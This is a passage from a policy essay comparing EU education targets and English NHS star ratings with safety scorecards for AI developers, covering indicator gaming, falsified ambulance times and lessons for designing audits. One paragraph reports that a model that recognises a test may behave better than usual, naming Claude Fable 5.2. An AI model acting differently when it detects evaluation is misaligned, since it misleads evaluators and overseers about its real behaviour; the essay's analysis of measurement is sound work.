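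The amount of work involved may partly explain the fall in participation, since the Safety Index's shorter survey kept roughly the same number of respondents.

### How developers differ from governments

An AI developer with a bad safety record can lose business clients to competitors, whereas a country does not lose pupils to its neighbours because of a poor PISA result. Published comparisons have changed companies' behaviour in other industries. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) cites a review of six schemes that exposed poor performers. The review judged only one effective, a British index of car theft that put pressure on manufacturers. Another study, using more recent data, found that a second of the six, a US register of toxic releases, had also worked, with releases falling by 45% in its first eight years. Both schemes dealt with companies, while the other four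 dealt with hospitals or private individuals.

Competition should therefore make developers respond more strongly than governments did, though not always by becoming safer. It encourages them to disclose what reassures customers and withhold what would help rivals. It also makes promises harder to keep when they put a developer at a disadvantage, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its commitment to pause.

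A bad published result can push an organisation to improve even when it loses no customers. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes an experiment with hospitals in Wisconsin. Researchers published a report ranking 24 hospitals by quality of care, sent results privately to the managers of a second group, and gave a third group nothing. Hospitals in the first group made the most effort to improve, although patients did not noticeably switch between hospitals. Managers of the hospitals with poor results acted because they worried about their reputation.

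That experiment's researchers think such reports work when they rank performers, reach a wide public, are easy to understand and come out repeatedly. The Safety Index's letter grades meet these conditions better than the Monitor did, so one would expect a stronger response to them. The grades improved in the first year, but at most companies they stopped improving after December 2025.

The second difference is who supplies the data. National statistical offices collected most of the EU figures under common rules, so a minister could not leave out a bad year. Developers decide what to publish about their own conduct, and nobody routinely audits the documents that California requires. Low-effort disclosure and favourable definitions are therefore more likely among developers than among European governments, and harder to detect because there is often no second source to compare with.

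The tertiary target came too late to affect most of the people it measured, whereas an AI developer can respond before the next edition of a scorecard, which makes the effect of publication easier to see. But developers also replace their models within months, so a company's score may be for a different product each time. Such breaks in series are normal with AI models but were only an occasional problem in the education statistics.

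Frequent grading could also give developers a reason to hold back. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a "ratchet effect" in Soviet industry. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director exceeded the plan by 5% but never by 25%. Testers who raise their standard whenever companies reach it could create the same incentive. Competition works against this, because customers would not see the safeguards a developer hid.

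The last of these differences has no real parallel in education. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, as Claude Fable 5.2 did, and this can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Recognition can also lower a score, but on balance it probably makes outside results improve faster than real behaviour, which is another reason the fourth prediction fails.

### England's hospital and ambulance targets

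The EU targets carried no penalty, so they are a poor guide to what developers will do when they face large fines or blocked releases. England's health service is a better guide. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, ambulances and other health services, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The ratings covered only hospitals at first, and every type of trust from 2003. They depended mainly on a few key targets. In the first year, twelve hospital trusts got no stars and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

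Scotland and Wales had similar health services and also greatly increased spending on them in these years, but they had no star ratings. This gave researchers a comparison group, which they lacked for the EU targets.

English ambulance services had to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The table, based on figures from Bevan and Hamblin, gives the number of trusts that met this standard and two others. There were 32 trusts in the first year and 31 after that.

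| Standard | Role in the star rating | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target from 2002 | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of other calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Minor target until early 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of other calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

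Trusts improved most on the measures that their ratings depended on. In Scotland and Wales, ambulances still reached fewer than 60% of the most urgent calls in time. The Welsh government lowered its target to 65% and then to 60%, but the ambulance service missed both.

Hospital waiting times also fell sharply. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the changes in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004. They estimated that the English policy cut the share of patients waiting more than six months by about 20% and the share waiting more than a year by about 60%. The effect was smaller, but still clear, when they allowed for differences in spending or staff numbers.

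Besley and colleagues compared individual hospitals in England and Wales and found a similar result. At a typical English hospital, the limits of 18, 15 and 12 months almost eliminated longer waits.

Some of the improvement was false, because staff in about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times. Inspectors discovered this by counting how many responses took each length of time. The number should decline gradually as times get longer, but some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. The inspectors predicted the number of responses between eight and nine minutes from the number between seven and eight. In most of the suspicious trusts, the recorded number was outside the range that chance would explain. The corrections improved a trust's result by at most 6%, while results had risen by up to 20%, so most of the gain was probably real.

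Trusts could also record times accurately and still mislead, because each decided which calls were life-threatening. The share of calls classed that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Inspectors found firm evidence of deliberate misuse only once, but the definitions differed so much that the results were hardly comparable.

Hospitals had a four-hour limit for emergency patients, and some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff could treat them in time. Bevan and Hood report that 96% of patients left within four hours in 2004–05, according to official figures, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward the target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

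The wider harm seems to have been limited. Besley and colleagues found that hospitals at first delayed patients with shorter waits to treat those close to the limit. This raised the average wait by up to a month in the first two years, but the effect had disappeared by the fourth. Deaths declined steadily in English hospitals but not in Welsh ones, although death counts are a crude measure of quality. Inspections and other indicators in the star rating may have stopped hospitals from neglecting everything except waiting times.

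Harsh penalties don't explain all distortion. Scottish managers faced much weaker sanctions than English ones, but Scotland's published waiting figures were still misleading. They showed almost nobody waiting more than a year because they left out patients with certain codes, such as those who had postponed treatment or whom doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 the excluded patients made up 28% of everyone waiting. Propper and colleagues concluded that Scotland would have missed its target under English rules.

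Exposure did not stop the cheating either. Inspectors had named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but between April 2005 and July 2006 its staff altered the times of nearly 600 urgent calls. Auditors who checked 31 trusts in 2006 found that six had recorded times inaccurately, some because they started the clock late.

Ambulance services later missed the eight-minute target, as the EU missed its adult learning target. In 2012 officials split the most urgent calls into two groups. By December 2014 ambulances were reaching only 66.0% of the more critical group within eight minutes, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2014). New targets followed in 2017, and Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025) reports that services have consistently missed them since early 2021.

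For developers, this suggests that stronger penalties would bring both more real improvement and more manipulation. Manipulation is most likely where a company keeps its own records. Under California's law, for example, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the company discovers it, and usually only the company knows when that was. A company under pressure could start counting late, as some ambulance trusts did.

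The English results cannot show how large the penalties would have to be, because the policy combined targets, published ratings and threats to managers' jobs, and Propper and colleagues could not separate their effects. AI developers already face published ratings, but few of their executives are likely to lose their jobs because of a D grade.

### Can 27 governments predict a few companies?

A sceptic could reject the whole comparison. The EU gave every government one set of targets at the same time, and the results are hard to explain even within education. There are only about a dozen important AI developers, and a change of leadership or a lawsuit can alter what any of them does in ways that no statistical pattern among governments can forecast.

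The European numbers don't carry over to AI developers. Austria's 11-point gain from a new definition doesn't show how much a developer could gain from one, and there is no reason to expect a particular share of companies to stop at a threshold.

The comparison is more useful for identifying the conditions that make a figure misleading. Austria's rate depended on how officials classified a diploma, whereas no ministry could set PISA's questions or its pass mark. English ambulance trusts recorded their own response times and suffered if they were bad. These conditions vary between indicators within one country, so they do not depend on governments and companies being alike. They also explain why two of the predictions fail for AI, since outsiders write the scorecards' definitions and developers can change a model quickly.

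Such explanations are easy to find afterwards, so predictions made in advance would be a fairer test. If the conditions matter as much as the European and English cases suggest, developers' own risk ratings should improve more after thresholds change than when they stay the same. Incident reports should also cluster just before the legal deadline, as ambulance times did at eight minutes. If neither happens over the next few years, the sceptic will have a much stronger case.

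### What the cases support in the design of indicators

Definitions should stay the same for as long as they remain usable. The early leaving indicator has an obvious weakness, but because the EU kept it, anyone can follow the rate back to 2002. The nine indicators that the Transparency Index left unchanged likewise allow comparison between 2024 and 2025. Safety tests cannot stay completely fixed, because developers can train models on familiar questions and attackers find new methods. Testers could keep one secret set of questions unchanged to track the trend and replace the rest, although the secret set would also lose value if developers learned what was in it.

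When a definition has to change, the publisher should give results under both versions for at least one edition, because the change can reverse a comparison. Scotland had a smaller share of patients who had waited more than six months than England when the coded patients were left out, but a larger share from 2000 onwards when they were included. The Commission could have prevented a misunderstanding about Austria's tertiary rate by printing the 2014 figure under both the old and the new classification. Anthropic could rate each risk under its previous thresholds as well as its current ones. The Stanford team could score a few companies with both sets of questions, which would take much less work than scoring all of them twice.

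Someone other than the company should do the measuring, or at least check the records. Only a survey of patients revealed the gap between 96% and 77% in English emergency departments. Bevan and Hood recommend systematic audits of the data and some unpredictability about when and how inspectors check. Both would work for AI developers. An evaluator with access to a company's logs could pick incidents at random and compare the recorded times with the original messages. Unannounced tests would give a developer less opportunity to prepare, but they would not help with models that detect a test from its content.

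Outside measurement does not make anyone act on the results. PISA was the hardest of the EU indicators to manipulate, and governments mostly failed to improve their results on it.

Regulators should collect data before they set targets. Nobody could check the EU's target for vocational training abroad, because ministers had set it before any common figures existed. A target for AI incidents would have the same problem today, because regulators do not know how many serious incidents developers have in a normal year, or how many incidents developers miss. A low number could result from safe models or poor monitoring, and a developer could meet a target either way. California's first annual summaries, due from January 2027, could provide a starting point if the state uses the same definition every year.

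Waiting for good data before setting a target is risky, because the data can make a target harder to agree on, as may have happened with the language benchmark. The target for graduates who had studied abroad came before the data and helped bring about the law that made governments collect them. Regulators could reduce the risk of waiting by making reporting compulsory first and committing in advance to a date for setting the target.
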